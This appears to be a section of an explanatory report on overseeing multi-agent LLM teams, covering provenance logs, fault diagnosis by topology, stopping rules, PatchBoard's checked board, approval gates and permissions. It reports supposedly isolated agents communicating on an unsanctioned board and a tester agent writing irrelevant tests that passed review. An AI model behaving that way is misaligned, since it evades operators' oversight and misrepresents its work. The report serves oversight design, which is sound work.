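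On a board, the operator can read the current findings directly but needs a history to learn where they came from, especially if agents edit or delete entries. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial store that records who wrote each entry and which earlier entries it was based on. The researchers, some of whom work for the vendor, traced all 50 of their four-step chains of entries back to the right writers.

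The planned topology may also differ from the real one. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

### Diagnosing a fault from the team's topology

An operator can try to reconstruct from a log how a team's agents were connected (its topology), and use that to work out what went wrong. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MAScope that does this. First, a language model and a set of rules identify who passed information to whom, and classify the team as layered, centralized, decentralized or a shared message pool. A second model then identifies which of 14 types of failure occurred, given the log, the topology, a description of the topology's typical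 faults, and how often each type occurred in earlier teams with that topology.

In the 851 logs of the main test, layered teams tended to lose information as it passed from one agent to the next, and centralized teams had more trouble with checking. Agents sharing a pool more often ignored the specification, contradicted earlier work or acted against their own reasoning. In one team with a shared pool, a reviewer asked for tests of interrupted file transfers. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and they passed the next review.

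Information about the topology helped a cheap model, gpt-mini, much more than the more expensive gpt-5.4. The F1 score for gpt-mini, averaged over the 14 failure types, rose from 0.173 to 0.350 when the topology was supplied and to 0.346 when MAScope inferred it. The score for gpt-5.4 rose from 0.372 to 0.399. All these scores are low, so an operator still needs to check the diagnoses.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from topology. In the main test, all the shared-pool logs came from MetaGPT, all the layered ones from ChatDev and all the centralized ones from Magentic. The failure frequencies given to the model may therefore reflect what usually goes wrong in each framework rather than the topology. On 961 other logs with planted faults, gpt-mini's score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321.

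MAScope identified the topology correctly in 93.8 percent of the main logs. When Liu and colleagues built all four topologies in a single framework, its accuracy fell to 76.5 percent overall and 56.9 percent for shared pools. Perhaps pools are harder to recognise because an agent can read an entry without leaving a message that names its source. It would help if the board logged reads as well as writes.

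### Stopping the run

A hub that broadcasts once stops when its aggregator returns an answer, but teams whose agents react to each other need a stopping rule. Anthropic describes a loop in which one agent writes a finding, a second writes a follow-up, and the first responds to that, using up tokens without getting closer to an answer. Agents on a hub can get into the same loop if they subscribe to each other's output. Anthropic suggests a time limit, a rule that ends the run after a set number of rounds without new findings, or an agent that decides when the answer is good enough. LbMAS combines a deciding agent with a limit of four rounds.

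"No new findings" is hard to measure because two agents can word the same point differently every time. A fixed limit on rounds or spending doesn't require judging whether a finding is new. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to designing such loops, also recommends naming the possible end states in advance and never counting an error as a success. It warns that an unattended loop may take several consequential actions before anyone notices.

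Most frameworks already offer a limit on loops, but developers may leave it out or put it in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit. The program flagged 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is less than one percent of the projects. The true number is probably higher, because the search left out loops that show up only when agents run without making progress.

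In one confirmed case, the software called the model again whenever the model requested another web search, and added each exchange to the model's next input. The code's command to leave a loop applied only to an inner loop, so the outer loop ended only if the model stopped requesting searches.

An operator may also want to stop a team by hand. If an orchestrator or router fails, the whole team stops. Anthropic lists this as a weakness, but it also lets the operator stop the team by shutting down that one component. In an open store, the other agents carry on when one stops, so the operator has to halt each agent or cut off access to the store. With any design, an agent that has already started an action may still finish it.

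### PatchBoard: checking every change to the board

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, put an ordinary program between the agents and the board. A run works like this:

1. A language model called the Architect writes a plan for the task. The plan sets out the board's fields, the agents, what each agent may read and write, and which changes activate which agents.
2. The program, called the kernel, checks that the plan has a valid format and then runs the team.
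3. The kernel gives an agent only the fields it may read, shortened to fit a size limit.
4. The agent replies with a patch, a list of edits that each name a field. A patch can include a test that a field still has the value the agent read, so it fails if another agent has changed the field since.
5. The kernel applies the patch to a copy of the board and checks the format, the agent's permissions and the result. If every check succeeds, the copy becomes the new board. Otherwise the board stays as it was.
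6. The kernel logs the accepted or rejected patch and activates the next agents.

An operator can replay every change from the log without calling the models again. The kernel also serves as the control unit and can halt a run after repeated invalid patches, edits that change nothing, or a return to an earlier state of the board.

In the supplier example, such a kernel could let the contracts agent post its clause but stop it from overwriting the count of late deliveries. The records agent could replace 18 with 4, and the log would keep both figures, but the kernel could not check which was right.

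Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on a dining table. They compared it with a team built in LangGraph, which represents a workflow as a graph, and one built in Flock, a blackboard framework. The last column, tokens per attempt, can be calculated from the other figures.

| System | Tasks completed | Success rate | Tokens per completed task | Tokens per attempt |
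|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 of 630 | 84.6% | 45,500 | 38,500 |
| Flock | 388 of 630 | 61.6% | 64,200 | 39,500 |
| LangGraph | 194 of 630 | 30.8% | 368,300 | 113,400 |

PatchBoard and Flock used almost the same number of tokens per attempt, so PatchBoard's cost per completed task was lower almost entirely because it completed more tasks. In one run that the researchers broke down, the descriptions of fields and formats took up only 1.5 percent of the tokens, so the structure itself added few tokens.

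The 630 attempts were 126 tasks, each run five times with settings that make a model's output nearly repeatable. The repeats may therefore add little information, but a 23-point lead over Flock would be convincing even with 126 attempts.

### What the PatchBoard comparison leaves open

The result doesn't show how much of the lead came from checking the changes, because the teams differed in other ways. PatchBoard had a verifier that checked proposed actions, while the Flock team had only a planner and an executor. The LangGraph team had a supervisor, a planner, an actor and a critic. Each attempt had a limit of 20 steps and 60 seconds, so some of LangGraph's failures may have come from running out of time.

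Zhang and colleagues also tested a plain board and a structured board without the kernel's checks, and both completed fewer tasks than PatchBoard. Removing the patch format and field definitions more than doubled the tokens used per completed task. Giving agents the whole board instead of a selected view reduced success by a similar amount. The smallest view tested, 1,000 characters, worked best. Shorter, more relevant inputs probably explain a good part of PatchBoard's gain.

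The study used only one model, Qwen-plus, and included neither a single agent nor a hub with an aggregator for comparison. The lack of a single agent is important because ALFWorld tasks consist of sequential steps, and single agents did better than teams on that kind of work in Minecraft.

The researchers planted 200 faults of each type to test the checks more directly. The first four rows show how often the fault got onto the board, and the last row shows how often the system stopped a loop.

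| Fault | Plain board | Structured board | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of value | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Edit without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Loop stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

The design should produce these zeros if the kernel has no bugs. False claims still got through 43 percent of the time because a false statement can have the right format and come from an agent with permission to write it. On 240 factual questions from HotpotQA, the three systems were about equally accurate, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. PatchBoard gives an operator a reliable record of who changed what, but someone still has to check whether the claims are true.

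### Requiring approval before an action

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* recommends human approval for any irreversible action. Approval works only if software holds the action until someone approves it. An agent that can send emails directly may send one before its message reaches the hub or the board.

A board can hold an action until a verifier accepts it, as PatchBoard does before sending actions to the simulation. In the apple task, the actor cleaned the apple and then proposed putting it on the table before walking there. The verifier rejected the proposal and asked for a correction. A person could take the verifier's place for expensive or risky steps.

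On a hub, agents can publish proposed actions to an approval topic, and a separate program can carry out the approved ones. But three responders working in parallel might each ask to email supplier A about its late deliveries, and a person reviewing the requests one at a time could approve all three. It is simpler to give responders read-only access and leave all outside actions to the aggregator or a lead agent.

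### Limiting who may read and write

Permission checks on a hub are of little use if agents can subscribe to any topic. On a board, the checks have to cover every way an agent can read an entry, and developers can easily miss one, as they did in MemClaw. Its search enforced limits on which agents could see an entry, but an agent with the entry's ID could fetch it directly, even if the entry belonged to another agent of the same customer. The service's operator fixed this after Margalit and colleagues reported it.

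Controls on writing can also block a correction. MemClaw rejected new entries that closely resembled existing ones before running a slower check for contradictions. In the supplier example, "A was late 4 times" looks much like "A was late 18 times", so a store with this rule might discard the correct count as a duplicate.

When agents disagree about an entry, the software needs a rule for what to keep. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several: keep the latest version, keep every version, require a set number of agents to agree, weight claims by the agents' confidence, or give each part of the store an owner. Requiring agreement would work badly for the supplier team, because only the contracts agent can read the clause. Ownership suits the team better and is easy to audit, but an owner's mistake stays until the owner corrects it.

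### Adding and removing agents

Adding an agent is easiest on a hub, because the other agents need no changes. But an aggregator that waits for a fixed number of answers needs the new count.

On a blackboard, the control unit needs a description of a new agent before it can call on that agent. PatchBoard is stricter because the Architect defines the agents and their permissions at the start, so an operator who wanted to add an agent partway through would probably need a new plan. This makes the team less flexible but prevents an unknown agent from joining unnoticed.

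Removing an agent doesn't undo its influence on the others' work. On a board, a record of sources like MemClaw's lets the operator find the entries based on the removed agent's claims and have the other agents redo them. On a hub, cancelling the agent's subscriptions stops new messages from reaching it, but the other agents may still have its old claims in their inputs.
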